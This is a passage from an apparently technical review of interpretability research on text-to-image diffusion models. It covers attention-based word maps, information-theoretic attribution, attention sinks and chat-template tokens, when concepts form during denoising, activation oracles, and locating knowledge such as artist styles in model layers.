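| Method | Learned from outlined objects | COCO captions, 80 kinds | COCO captions, all nouns | Swapped nouns, 80 kinds | Swapped nouns, all nouns |
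|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Former | Yes | 82.0 | 27.4 | 85.0 | 25.9 |
| CLIPSeg | Yes | 74.2 | 67.0 | 79.0 | 64.5 |
| DAAM, τ = 0.4 | No | 62.8 | 58.8 | 64.8 | 62.2 |
| STEGO | No | 42.0 | 61.3 | 38.2 | 56.6 |
| PiCIE + H | No | 31.7 | 22.3 | 35.9 | 29.2 |
| Marking the whole picture | No | 21.7 | 20.6 | 24.8 | 24.0 |

DAAM did well for a method that was not trained to outline objects. It had an advantage over STEGO and PiCIE, though, because it used the object names in the prompt. CLIPSeg, which also uses object names, scored higher than DAAM on every reported measure.

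Outlines only work for things with edges, and in a picture of people running, it is unclear whether "running" belongs to the legs alone or also to the swinging arms. Tang and colleagues used human raters for such words. They sampled 200 words from each of the 14 most common parts of speech in COCO captions, generated a picture and a map for each word, and asked three people to rate how well the highlighted area reflected it. Raters found words like "the" too abstract to judge, and only six parts of speech had enough ratings left. On average, they rated maps for nouns, proper nouns, verbs and adjectives close to "good" and maps for numerals and adverbs closer to "fair".

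These ratings measure whether a map looks plausible. Tang and colleagues concede that different maps could explain the same word, and that a map for "quickly" might fit "running" equally well. A rater cannot tell which of two plausible maps matches what the network did.

### Entangled animals and adjectives

The maps were more useful for finding faults in the model. Tang and colleagues compared maps of different words from the same prompt and found that even those of unrelated words had an average intersection over union of 47.5%. Adjectives' maps tended to spread well beyond those of their nouns, though one would expect the map for "rusty" to lie inside the map for "shovel". On average, the adjective's map covered 77.6% of the noun's map, while the noun's covered only 62.4% of the adjective's.

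Pairs of similar objects caused a different problem. Tang and colleagues wrote 1,000 prompts of the form "a giraffe and a zebra", half with two objects from the same category and half with unrelated ones, such as a cake and a bus. Stable Diffusion drew both objects for 61% of the unrelated pairs and 52% of the similar ones. The maps of similar objects overlapped by 46.7%, compared with 22.9% for unrelated objects. The model drew both objects more than 70% of the time when the overlap was low, but at most 36% of the time when it was high.

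Overlap is therefore a good warning sign, but it could be a result of the failure rather than its cause. If the picture contains only one animal, the maps for "giraffe" and "zebra" may both cover it because there is no other animal to cover. *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) gives an example with a cat and a frog, in which Stable Diffusion left out the frog and the map for "frog" highlighted irrelevant parts of the picture. The paper calls such maps misleading and rejects them as explanations. Its method adjusts the latent during generation so that neglected words get more attention. With this change, both animals appeared and their maps matched them. This suggests that attention affects whether an object appears, although changing the latent can affect the picture in other ways too.

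Tang and colleagues' experiment with adjectives is more awkward for DAAM because it suggests that the maps can miss part of a word's effect on the image. They replaced "rusty" with "metallic" or "wooden" in the prompt "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed". To keep the layout the same, they forced the model to reuse all the cross-attention weights from the original prompt. The shed still changed, turning grey with the metallic shovel and wooden with the wooden one. In another prompt, a "smooth" ball rolled down flatter ground than a "bumpy" one, and a "spiky" ball produced spiky blades of grass.

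Some of this may be desirable, since rusty shovels are often kept in rusty sheds. The three shovel pictures had the same attention weights but different sheds, so the adjective must have acted through the value vectors, which carry the information that attention passes on from each token. For example, the text encoder may have mixed "wooden" into the vector for "shed". DAAM records only the weights, so its maps for these prompts would be identical.

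### Measuring information instead of attention

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, proposed a measure that does not use attention at all. It relies on a mathematical link between removing noise and probability. If a network estimates noise as well as possible, the size of its errors determines how probable a picture x is. A caption y that fits the picture makes the errors smaller, and the reduction gives the information in the caption:

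log p(x | y) − log p(x) = ½ ∫ average of [‖ε − ε̂(z)‖² − ‖ε − ε̂(z | y)‖²] dα

Here z is the picture with noise ε added, and α is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. The integral covers all noise levels, from an almost clean picture to almost pure noise.

For heat maps, Kong and colleagues use a variant that compares the two noise estimates directly. It has the same average and is never negative. To measure what one word adds, they run the network on the noisy picture with the full caption and again without the word:

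iⱼ(x; y | c) = ½ ∫ average of (ε̂(z | c) − ε̂(z | y, c))ⱼ² dα

Now y is the single word, c is the rest of the caption, and j is a position in the latent. If removing the word leaves the noise estimate at position j unchanged, the word's score there is zero. Classifier-free guidance makes a similar comparison but removes the whole caption. The formulas are exact only for a perfect denoiser, so with a real network the result may be too high or too low.

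On photographs from COCO, the information maps outlined objects slightly less accurately than DAAM, with an intersection over union of 32–34% compared with about 35%. They tended to highlight distinctive details, such as faces or an elephant's tusks. Combining the two kinds of map raised the score to over 42%, so the two must contain partly different evidence.

The more important test was whether either score could predict the effect of deleting a word from the caption. Kong and colleagues converted real photographs to noise with a deterministic sampler, then reversed the process with one word missing and measured how much the picture changed. In a picture of a woman in a hospital, deleting "bed" had no effect, presumably because the model tends to put hospital patients in beds anyway. The information score for "bed" was correctly low. Attention did not reliably identify such cases, because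 a word's map could highlight the right object even when deleting the word changed nothing. Across the photographs, the information score predicted the size of the change much better than attention did.

The test favours the information score somewhat, because computing the score involves removing the word. The score was also poor at predicting where large changes would occur. In one picture that changed throughout, the pixel-by-pixel correlation with the actual change was 0.25 for information and −0.21 for attention. In another, where the change stayed local, the correlations were 0.73 and 0.77. A small difference at the first step can spread through the whole picture in later steps, and neither map shows this spread.

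Kong and colleagues suggest that their measure could help with models available only through a service, since it does not depend on the network's design. But the measure requires the network's noise estimates for chosen pictures and noise levels. Ordinary image services return only finished pictures, so a company would have to offer special research access.

### Concept maps for diffusion transformers

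In a U-Net, researchers can easily make a map for a word that was never in the prompt, because the text vectors stay the same throughout the network. *BiasMap* (2025) does this to look for social bias. In a diffusion transformer such as FLUX.1, the text tokens change from layer to layer and influence the image, so adding a word to the prompt would change the image the researcher wants to explain.

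*ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by adding extra tokens for words such as "dragon" or "sky". These concept tokens pass through the layers with the same parameters as the prompt's tokens. They receive information from the image and from each other but send none to the image or the prompt, so adding them doesn't change the picture.

At each layer the method compares the output of the attention step at each image position, oₓ, with its output for each concept, o_c:

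map = softmax(oₓ · o_c)

The softmax runs over the concepts, so at every position a larger share for "dragon" leaves less for the other concepts, such as "sky". The final map is the average of the results over several layers. Unlike raw attention weights, the outputs include the values that attention has passed on.

The table shows scores on real photographs, again as average intersection over union in percent. ImageNet-Segmentation has 4,276 photographs with one main object each, and Pascal VOC has photographs with one or more kinds of object. DINO is a vision model that does not use text.

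| Method | Model | ImageNet-Segmentation | Pascal VOC, one kind of object | Pascal VOC, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention | FLUX.1 | 71.0 | 76.5 | 51.4 |
| Raw attention weights | FLUX.1 | 59.9 | 54.8 | 27.0 |
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion XL | 64.6 | 56.0 | 11.0 |
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion 2 | 47.6 | 45.0 | – |
| DINO attention | DINO | 69.4 | 64.3 | – |

Further tests on ImageNet-Segmentation support the design. The score fell from 71.0% to 62.0% when the concepts could not exchange information with each other, and comparing the value vectors instead of the outputs gave only 29.7%. The maps were best when the photograph was about half noise.

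Scores like these depend heavily on the pictures and on how the researchers set up the comparison, so only scores from the same test are comparable. DAAM on a Stable Diffusion 2 model scored about 63% on Tang and colleagues' generated pictures, 48% here and 35% in Kong and colleagues' test.

Helbling and colleagues have shown convincingly that FLUX.1 represents a dog at the positions where the dog appears. Their maps cannot show why a generated dog appeared, because the concept tokens are designed not to influence the picture. The tests also used photographs that FLUX.1 had not generated, so the maps could not have explained the effect of a prompt.

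### Blocking the tokens that get the most attention

If attention showed which tokens matter, blocking the most-attended one should do serious damage. Wu and Summa (2026) tested this on Stable Diffusion 3 in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*. An attention sink is a token that draws a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. For each head and step, they blocked the token that received the most attention on average. They used 553 prompts, with the same seeds with and without the block. In a middle layer, blocking reduced this token's share of attention from about 9.5% to almost zero.

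The pictures still matched their prompts. An automatic score of this match fell by 0.0005, well within the 0.002 margin that Wu and Summa treated as no real difference. Stable Diffusion XL, which has a U-Net, gave a similar result in a smaller test.

The pictures did change, however. With a stronger form of blocking, the visual difference from the original was about six times as large as after blocking a random token. Blocking ten or more tokens also lowered a score that predicts which pictures people prefer. So the most-attended tokens affected how the scene looked, but the model could show what the prompt asked for without them. Automatic scores can miss finer errors, such as a colour on the wrong object. Wu and Summa also did not establish whether the blocked tokens were words from the prompt or padding.

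### When the prompt's meaning moves to other tokens

Chat templates are a further complication in newer models. Qwen-Image takes its text vectors from a language model built for conversation, so the software wraps every prompt in a chat template, fixed text that marks who is speaking. After every prompt, the image network receives the same five template tokens: a marker that closes the user's turn, a line break, a marker that opens the next turn, the word "assistant" and another line break.

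Li, Li and colleagues found in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) that, for 553 short prompts, these five template tokens received 19% of the image positions' attention on average and the prompt received 4.6%. The rest went to other image positions. Long prompts received more attention in total than the template, but each template token still got about seven times as much as each prompt token. The template also received more attention than short prompts did in FLUX.2 and Krea-2-Turbo, two models with different text encoders.

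To test whether the template tokens do anything, Li and colleagues first replaced the tokens' starting vectors with an average from 100 other prompts. The picture usually stayed almost the same, so these tokens contain little information about the prompt when they enter the image network. A few pictures lost their object or showed the wrong number of objects, mostly when guidance was weak.

Li and colleagues next blocked attention in a few-step version of Qwen-Image while it generated an apple in a single step. The apple stayed largely intact when the template tokens couldn't attend to the prompt, but stopping them from attending to the image destroyed the apple within the first two blocks. They conclude that the meaning of "apple" passes from the prompt to the image in the first block and from the image to the template tokens in the second. Later blocks can then get that meaning from the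 template tokens without attending to the prompt again.

They also ran the model on "An apple" and "A banana" and copied the queries, keys and values of individual heads from the banana run into the apple run. Starting with the heads that attended most to the prompt's words did not produce a banana, but when they started with the heads that attended least, the apple became a banana after they had copied about 18% of the 1,440 heads.

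This last result is weaker evidence for the template tokens' role than it seems, because each copied head also brought over information from the banana's image positions. Li and colleagues therefore tried copying only the template tokens' queries, keys and values. The apple soon disappeared but no banana replaced it, and the picture moved towards what the model draws without a prompt. Copying only the prompt's tokens changed little until it was done in nearly all blocks. Li and colleagues accept that the prompt's tokens and especially the image positions hold part of the object's identity. The template tokens seem necessary for keeping the apple, but they do not contain enough information to specify a banana.

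Switching off attention heads gave another mixed result. Li and colleagues disabled 288 heads during the last 80% of the steps and measured how often the objects in the picture were correct. The unmodified model scored 76.1%.

| Heads switched off | Correct pictures |
|---|---|
| Those attending most to the prompt's words | 75.5% |
| Those attending most to the template tokens | 69.6% |
| Random selection | 51.3% |

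The heads that attend most to the prompt's words are evidently not very important at this stage, even though they give a word map its strongest signal. But the heads that attend to the template don't seem to be the most important ones either, since removing them did no more damage than removing heads at random. The random selection probably included heads that connect image positions with each other, and switching off even a small share of those broke the picture into incoherent patches.

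Wu and Summa found that Stable Diffusion 3 still worked when the most-attended token in each head was blocked, while Li and colleagues found that the apple disappeared from Qwen-Image's output when they replaced the template tokens. These results are compatible because Stable Diffusion 3 has no chat template, and blocking one token per head is a milder intervention than replacing a group of tokens across many blocks. *TSGate* (2026) cites both studies and notes that research has mostly examined attention sinks in isolation.

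A word's attention map in Qwen-Image can therefore mislead even when its outline is right. For the prompt "An apple", the marker that closes the user's turn received over 13% of the image's attention at the noisiest step, more than six times as much as the word "apple". A DAAM-style map for "apple" would scale the word's small share to full brightness and leave out the marker.

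## When each part of an image is decided during denoising

A diffusion model uses the same weights to place a monkey in the first steps and sharpen its fur in the last ones. Data from one step, such as a single attention map, therefore covers only a small part of how the model makes a picture. *Diffusion Models Are Innate One-Step Generators* (2024) found that layers activate to different degrees at different steps, so a component that affects the layout at step 3 may do something else at step 25.

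Later steps can also amplify or undo what earlier steps did. Kong and colleagues' experiments showed amplification, when deleting one word changed a whole picture. Gandikota and Bau (2025) give an example of undoing in *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*. They use the network's noise estimate at an intermediate step to calculate the finished picture it implies. When Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) was given the prompt "Image of dog and cat sitting on sofa", the picture calculated partway through contained a cat's face, but the final picture had only a dog. Someone who examined only the final picture might conclude that the model had ignored the word "cat".

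*ReState* (2026), a study of removing objects from images, measured how much changing a single pass of the network affects the result. When SDXL ran for 50 steps, later steps largely removed the effect of an early change. So changing an activation at one step can have little effect on the final image even if the model uses that activation.

### Depth and objects in the early steps

In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) tested whether Stable Diffusion 1.4 represents the geometry of a scene while the picture still looks like noise. They used linear probes, simple models that predict a property from a weighted sum of activations. One kind predicted which parts of the picture belonged to the main object, and another predicted how far each part was from the viewer. Chen and colleagues trained separate probes for 16 layers at each of 15 denoising steps.

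Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures and kept 617. Most of the discarded pictures were corrupted, had no depth or had no clear main object. They also removed explicit sexual and violent images on ethical grounds, so their results don't cover such images.

They scored the outlines with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. At the last step, the probes averaged 0.85, compared with at most 0.30 for probes on a network with random weights. Accuracy hardly improved after step 5. A probe could outline the main object at step 2, when a standard object detector found nothing in the decoded image. In a picture of a hotel room, a probe recovered the layout by step 5, but a standard depth estimator failed until step 11.

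The detector and depth estimator were designed for clean images, so their failure on noisy ones is weak evidence. The autoencoder, which receives the same noisy latent as the denoising network, is a better comparison. Chen and colleagues also trained probes on the autoencoder's activations, and at step 5 these scored 0.15 for the main object, compared with 0.84 for probes on the denoising network. The denoising network had evidently computed information about the scene that was not easy to read from the latent.

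A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Chen and colleagues also edited the activations to see whether the image changed. They shifted an object's outline by 90 to 120 pixels in each direction, then adjusted the activations in the first five steps until the probe predicted the new outline, keeping the prompt and starting noise the same. In about 1,850 trials, the new object's outline matched the shifted one with a median Dice score of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original object. A similar intervention on depth in the first three steps also worked. This is good evidence that the model uses these representations, but it covers only simple geometry in an early model.

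### Does the layout come before the style?

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, looked for a wider range of content in the same version of Stable Diffusion. They trained separate sparse autoencoders on activations from the beginning, middle and end of a 50-step process. They labelled each feature with the objects that usually appeared where it was active, and used the labels to predict where each noun in a new prompt would appear in the final image.

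At the first step, the predictions had an average intersection over union of about 26% with the objects in the finished pictures. This is a rough match at best, since marking the whole image scored 21–25% in Tang and colleagues' test, which used different pictures. Accuracy had levelled off by the middle of the process, but the features still became more specific after that. For example, the predicted area for "church" included the doors and windows at the middle step but not at the end.

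Tinaz and colleagues then tried to move a bee, a book or a dog into one quarter of the picture by strengthening its features there and weakening them elsewhere. In a second experiment, they added a feature for a cartoon look, a beach or a painting across the whole picture.

| Part of the process | Moving an object | Adding a style |
|---|---|---|
| First 40% | Worked, but needed a strong intervention | Changed the layout without adding the style |
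| Next 40% | Failed, and distorted the picture | Worked, and kept the layout |
| Last 20% | Changed only small details | Changed only fine texture |

In one attempt to move a book during the middle stage of denoising, the large book stayed in place and a tea cup turned into a second book.

The early interventions probably had to be strong because the U-Net's skip connections carry activations directly from its first half to its second, bypassing the block that Tinaz and colleagues changed. Guidance also runs the model without a prompt, and that pass provides another bypass. Tinaz and colleagues name the skip connections as a limitation and expect diffusion transformers to avoid the problem.

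Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, reached a conclusion about style that is hard to reconcile with this one. They started generating an image from a prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person" and switched partway to "a realistic photo of an old person". They then used a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to check whether the finished picture showed an old person. They repeated this with the switch at different steps, for about 800 concept descriptions in five models, including SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1.

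Style, colour, weather, season and time of day appeared in the picture only if they were added to the prompt early in denoising. Age and gender could usually be added as late as the middle, and accessories somewhat later. In Tinaz and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, adding a style in the early stage did not work well.

The two experiments measure different things. A new prompt acts through the model's usual text route at every remaining step, and the test finds the last point at which it still works. Tinaz and colleagues instead added one direction to the activations of one block during one part of the process. They chose their style features at the middle step and picked the early equivalents by the similarity of their word labels, so a poor match could explain why the early "cartoon" feature changed the layout but not the style. Their result shows that this intervention works best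 in the middle, but the model may begin to settle the style earlier.

The timing also varies by model and scene. Sammani and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, which use flow matching, fixed most concepts earlier than the other three models. Unusual combinations, such as a horse in a living room, also had to enter the prompt earlier than common ones, such as a cat in a living room.

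### Asking questions about an unfinished picture

A probe predicts only the property it was trained to predict. In November 2026, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu introduced a more flexible tool, the Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle (DAO), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*. It adapts a method from language model research in which one model receives another's activations and answers questions about them.

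DAO works with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which represents a 512-by-512-pixel picture as a 32-by-32 grid of tokens with 1,536 numbers each. A small convolutional network shrinks this grid to 8 by 8 and converts each of the 64 tokens into a vector that matches the input size of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These vectors replace 64 placeholder tokens in front of a question such as "What color is the hat?", which the language model then answers.

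For training, Yamamoto and colleagues generated 500,000 pictures, each from its own prompt, and recorded activations from three of the model's 24 blocks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna wrote roughly 2.5 million question-answer pairs. Two in five questions were about something in the prompt, such as what a person is repairing. The others were about details the prompt didn't specify, such as the colour of the letter in a picture from the prompt "capital letter a". Yamamoto and colleagues filtered out many questions that GPT-5.6 Luna could answer from the wording alone.

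They trained three versions of DAO, one each for steps 6, 13 and 21 of a 28-step process. Each took about nine days on one A100 processor. They tested them on 6,000 questions about 1,000 new pictures and compared them with three baselines:

- DAO without any activations, which has to guess from the question.
- DAO with activations shuffled between questions, so that they usually belong to the wrong picture.
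- A vision-language model with 11 billion parameters, which sees the finished picture implied by the noise estimate at that step.

DAO beat all three at every step tested. The table gives the percentage of answers at step 6 that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash judged correct.

| Method | Details in the prompt | Details the prompt left open |
|---|---|---|
| DAO without activations | 12.2 | 35.9 |
| DAO with shuffled activations | 22.2 | 37.5 |
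| Vision-language model | 24.0 | 43.5 |
| DAO | 55.3 | 66.6 |

More than a third of the open details were evidently easy to guess. The version with shuffled activations is the most useful baseline, because it had the same training as DAO and still scored 29 points lower on these details. DAO also did better on them than a vision-language model that received both the decoded picture and the prompt, so it was not simply recovering the prompt from the activations. This lead is less clear evidence, because the vision-language model had no comparable training on blurred intermediate pictures.

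DAO recovered the prompt rather poorly. At step 6, it correctly answered 55% of the questions about the prompt's contents, compared with roughly 80–90% for models given the prompt.

### Which details become readable first

Yamamoto and colleagues sorted the questions about open details into 12 categories. Accuracy for object placement, the presence of objects, lighting and viewpoint improved relatively little between steps 6 and 21, which suggests that the model determines these early. Accuracy improved much more for textures, specific types of object, clothing, hair and colours. Most of the improvement for colours and materials came before step 13, while accuracy for the number of objects rose sharply after that step.

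The early result for lighting fits Sammani and colleagues' finding that time of day and weather are decided early. The later improvement for colour fits less well, since they also counted colour among the early concepts. The colour of one small object may be decided later than the colours of the whole scene, or DAO may simply be worse at extracting colours from early activations. Yamamoto and colleagues note that low accuracy can result from either missing information or a failure to read it.

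Each version of DAO was also less accurate at steps further from the one it was trained for. The activations apparently represent the same kinds of content differently as denoising progresses, at least in ways that affect DAO's accuracy.

### From readable information to control

To see whether DAO had learned more than accidental patterns, Yamamoto and colleagues used it to change pictures. They chose a question and a desired answer, such as "Pencil" for the picture's medium, and trained a small set of additional weights in Stable Diffusion so that DAO would give this answer at step 6. A second training goal kept DAO's answers about the subject and composition close to the originals.

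The researchers tested eight attributes, including watercolour, rain and golden-hour light, and compared methods at settings that changed the pictures by similar amounts. With the smallest permitted change, DAO produced the desired attribute in 41% of pictures on average, compared with 17% for Concept Sliders, an existing method that learns from pairs of phrases, and 16% for the same training with a vision-language model in place of DAO. With the largest permitted change, the results were 81% for DAO, 76% for Concept Sliders and 31% for the vision-language model version. DAO did worse than both alternatives at making compositions minimal with the smallest permitted change. The researchers chose the strength of each method on the same 32 prompts per attribute that they used to report the results, so the figures may be somewhat too high for all three.

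In another test, they used DAO to rank 1,375 components by their estimated effect on an attribute, such as whether the subject was wet. They then replaced the top components' outputs with those from a picture with the other value of the attribute. Replacing the top four changed the attribute in 56% of cases, compared with 33% for four components chosen with the vision-language model and 8% for four random ones. Replacing DAO's top 32 changed it in 86% of cases.

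These experiments make it unlikely that DAO relies only on meaningless patterns, but they don't show that Stable Diffusion uses the specific information behind any one answer. The steering method changed weights in many blocks and acted at all 28 steps, and the replacements also occurred at every step. A direct test would remove the information behind an answer at step 6 and check whether only the corresponding detail changed in the final picture.

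*Where to Look Is Not How to Fix* (2026) gives a reason to insist on such tests. It examined prompts for which diffusion models compose the scene incorrectly. Activations in the text encoder best predicted which prompts would fail, but interventions to correct the failures were most effective in the later blocks of the denoising network.

DAO's answers may not faithfully describe the activations, because its training rewards correct answers about the finished picture even when they are guesses. If the activations show a beach, for example, the language model may infer daylight from its general knowledge. About a third of its answers on open details at step 6 were wrong, and wrong answers can be as fluent as correct ones. DAO shows convincingly that activations contain information about the final picture before people or vision models can see it, but individual answers are predictions that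 still need checking.

Yamamoto and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one diffusion model, one size of that model and one training run per step, because training DAO is expensive. They also relied on language models to judge the answers and did not have people check those judgments. GPT-5.6 Luna both wrote the training questions and judged the main results, but Gemini's judgments matched Luna's on more than 90% of DAO's answers at step 6.

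Yamamoto and colleagues excluded prompts that an automatic score or a keyword list marked as likely to be sexual or otherwise unsafe. Their experiments therefore do not show whether DAO would recognise a forbidden picture, though a company might want to use such a tool to stop one before it is complete.

Yamamoto and colleagues also discuss a related study, released in October 2026, in which Dahary and colleagues used a language model to read the text tokens in a diffusion transformer. They found that the tokens held a lot of information about the final image, even at early steps. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that text tokens in Qwen-Image take up information from the image. However, Dahary and colleagues asked only about pictures of a single person.

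### Are few-step models a good substitute?

Researchers can get around the problem of many steps by studying a model that needs only a few. Developers make such models by distillation, training a fast model to reproduce the results of a slower one. SDXL Turbo, a distilled version of SDXL, produces a picture in one to four steps. When it uses a single step, researchers have only one set of activations to record, and no later steps can undo an intervention's effects. SDXL Turbo also runs without classifier-free guidance by default, so researchers don't have a second pass to analyze.

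Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo in its one-step setting. Without further training, the same features also described activations well in SDXL Turbo's four-step setting and in the original SDXL over 20 steps. Adding the features changed SDXL's pictures in recognisable ways too. Gandikota and Bau found similar transfer between models with small sets of additional weights that control attributes such as age or a smile. Sets trained on SDXL worked in four distilled models, and most sets trained on distilled models worked in SDXL.

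Distilled models therefore seem to keep many of the original's features, though it is less certain that they use them in the same way. Surkov and colleagues suggest that SDXL Turbo settles the composition in one block, adds details in a later one and fills in colour and style in another. Other researchers had found a similar order across the steps of many-step models. If both accounts are right, distillation has moved part of this work from successive steps to successive layers, and a layer may have a different role in SDXL Turbo than in SDXL.

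Gandikota and Bau found that distilled models fixed most of a picture's structure in the first step, whereas SDXL needed about 30% of its steps to reach a comparable point. The distilled models' pictures from different seeds were also more alike. On a measure of visual difference, pictures from the same prompt averaged 0.264 for the distilled model and 0.337 for SDXL. When they used SDXL for the first step and the distilled model for the other three, the average rose to 0.350. This shows that the distilled model's first step causes much of the loss of variety, so few-step models are a particularly poor guide to how the starting noise influences the layout.

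The interventions in *ReState* support the same conclusion. Changes to a single pass had about ten times less effect on the final picture in 50-step SDXL than in the four-step model. Some of this difference is expected, because one pass is a fiftieth of the process in the 50-step model and a quarter in the four-step model. But the four-step model also responded differently to the two kinds of change when they were made in the first pass, and the 50-step model did not. Li and colleagues' apple experiment has the same uncertainty, because they traced the apple's meaning through a single step of a few-step version of Qwen-Image. The same exchange between tokens may occur in the full model, but it could happen again at every step there, so blocking it once might do much less damage.

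## Locating knowledge in the model's components

The prompt "a house in the style of Van Gogh" names a painter but doesn't describe his swirling brushstrokes, so the model has to get those from its weights. Several research groups have tried to find the components that supply such knowledge. Finding them would help an engineer remove one artist's style from a model without damaging the rest.

### Causal tracing

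The best-known method, causal tracing, comes from research on language models. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted it to Stable Diffusion 1.4. For the Van Gogh prompt, it works like this:

1. Run the model normally and record each layer's output. This is the clean run.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the word vectors for "Van Gogh". The picture loses the style.
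3. Repeat the corrupted run, but restore one layer by replacing its output with the recorded clean output at every denoising step.
4. Measure how much of the style returns, then do the same for the next layer.

The measure is the CLIP score, which is the similarity that CLIP assigns to a picture and a caption:

effect of a layer = |CLIPScore(restored picture, caption) − CLIPScore(corrupted picture, caption)|

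Suppose the corrupted picture scores 0.20, restoring one layer raises the score to 0.28, and restoring another raises it to 0.21. Only the first layer has a sizeable effect. The researchers set the cutoff for a sizeable effect by asking people whether restored pictures matched their captions, using ten prompts for each attribute.

Basu and colleagues traced objects, styles, colours and actions. They put less weight on viewpoint and the number of objects, because Stable Diffusion often gets these wrong even in a clean run.

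Effective layers appeared in many parts of the U-Net, with more in the second half than in the first. Which layers were effective depended on the attribute. Restoring the first self-attention layer, where image positions exchange information, brought back style but not objects, colours or actions. Restoring one cross-attention layer in the middle of the network brought back only actions.

The result for the text encoder was much simpler. For each of the four attributes, only the first self-attention layer, out of 24 layers in total, restored the attribute, and only at the last token of the subject, such as "Gogh". Similar experiments on language models had pointed to a different kind of layer, in the middle of the network.

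### Why the result did not carry over to newer models

A year later, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) repeated the tracing on more models in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They again found a single location in the text encoder for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, but not for SDXL or DeepFloyd IF, an open model inspired by Imagen. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 each use one CLIP encoder, while SDXL uses two and DeepFloyd uses T5. The researchers concluded that a single location arises only when a model uses one CLIP encoder and no other text encoder. Their results fit this conclusion, but the models also differ in other ways.

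The U-Net results also varied. Only about 5% of SDXL's layers had a clear effect, and DeepFloyd had no strong ones at all.

Basu and colleagues therefore developed another test, LocoGen. It gives a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a changed prompt, such as "a house in the style of a painting", while most layers receive the original prompt naming Van Gogh. If the picture loses Van Gogh's style, those layers control it. The method tries every group of neighbouring layers of a given size, starting with small groups and enlarging them until the effect is big enough. Testing groups of three among SDXL's 70 cross-attention layers takes 68 tests.

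The table shows the first layer of the group that controlled each kind of attribute. Each group had two to five layers. "Facts" are things like who the US president is.

| Model | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SDXL | 45 | 15 | 45 |
| DeepFloyd | Depends on the prompt | Depends on the prompt | Depends on the prompt |

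In DeepFloyd, knowledge of the British monarch depended on layers starting at layer 6 and knowledge of the US president on layers starting at layer 12, so even two facts of the same kind had different locations. In OpenJourney, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion, knowledge had the same locations as in Stable Diffusion 1.5, which suggests that architecture affects location more than fine-tuning data does. Five people compared 132 pairs of pictures made with and without the changed prompt and confirmed the expected change in 92.58% of cases.

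The two papers' findings on cross-attention can both be correct, though they seem to conflict, because they come from different tests. The first found that cross-attention mattered little, while the second controlled styles and objects through a few cross-attention layers. Restoring one layer, as in the first paper, tests whether that layer is sufficient to bring the style back while all the others still receive a corrupted prompt. Changing the prompt in a few layers, as in the second, tests whether the style still appears without them. A group of layers can be necessary for a style even if no single one of them is sufficient.

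### Locations in diffusion transformers

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, studied FLUX.1 and two other diffusion transformers, PixArt-α and SANA. Instead of testing every group of blocks, they first estimated how much each block takes from the relevant words. For text token j and image position i, the estimate is:

contributionᵢⱼ = ‖Σₕ attnᵢⱼʰ · vⱼʰ · Wₒʰ‖

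Here attn is the attention weight in head h, v is the token's value vector, and Wₒ is the matrix that converts the head's output before the block adds it to the image position. Unlike a DAAM map, this estimate accounts for the value vector, so a token with a high weight but a tiny value vector scores low.

The researchers averaged the scores over image positions, prompts and seeds, and ranked the blocks. They then checked the top blocks with an intervention much like LocoGen. They gave the chosen blocks the prompt "a character walking through a desert" and the rest of the model "the Batman walking through a desert".

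In PixArt-α, changing the prompt in four of the 28 blocks was enough to remove the recognisable style of about 80% of the artists tested, according to an automatic measure. Picasso's style typically required six to eight blocks and Van Gogh's about 12. In FLUX.1, changing two of the 57 blocks noticeably weakened copyrighted characters, while knowledge about animals was spread more widely.

Zarei and colleagues also compared their ranking with an exhaustive search over all 28 groups of six neighbouring blocks in PixArt-α. The best group lowered the CLIP score by 0.0232, and the six blocks with the highest contributions lowered it by 0.0194. The ranking was about 28 times faster, but it missed a better set of blocks, so a high contribution is only an approximate sign of a block's importance. The researchers acknowledge that no benchmark exists with known locations of knowledge.

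Li and colleagues found that information can reach the image through the chat template's tokens. A score based only on the word "Batman" would miss that information, so the ranking could be less reliable in a model like Qwen-Image.

Changing the prompt also cannot show where the model makes choices that the prompt leaves open, such as the colour of the flowers in "a photo of flowers". *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (Zaleska, Popek et al., 2026) generated pictures from such vague prompts, labelled them with a classifier and trained linear probes to predict the labels from each layer. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, probes after self-attention layers predicted the gender of the person pictured much better than probes after cross-attention layers.

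They then used the probes to push activations towards a man or a woman, aiming for equal numbers of each in the images. Their measure of imbalance, where zero is perfect balance, fell from 0.564 to 0.085 when they intervened after self-attention, but only to 0.365 when they intervened after cross-attention. This makes sense because cross-attention brings in the prompt, which does not mention gender. Where the model represents "woman" may therefore depend on whether the user asked for a woman or the model drew one unprompted.

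### Pictures from inside the text encoder

Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, examined the text encoder by turning its intermediate states into pictures. Normally, the denoising network receives the output of the encoder's last layer. The Diffusion Lens takes the output of an earlier layer l instead, rescales it with the encoder's own final normalisation step, and generates a picture from it:

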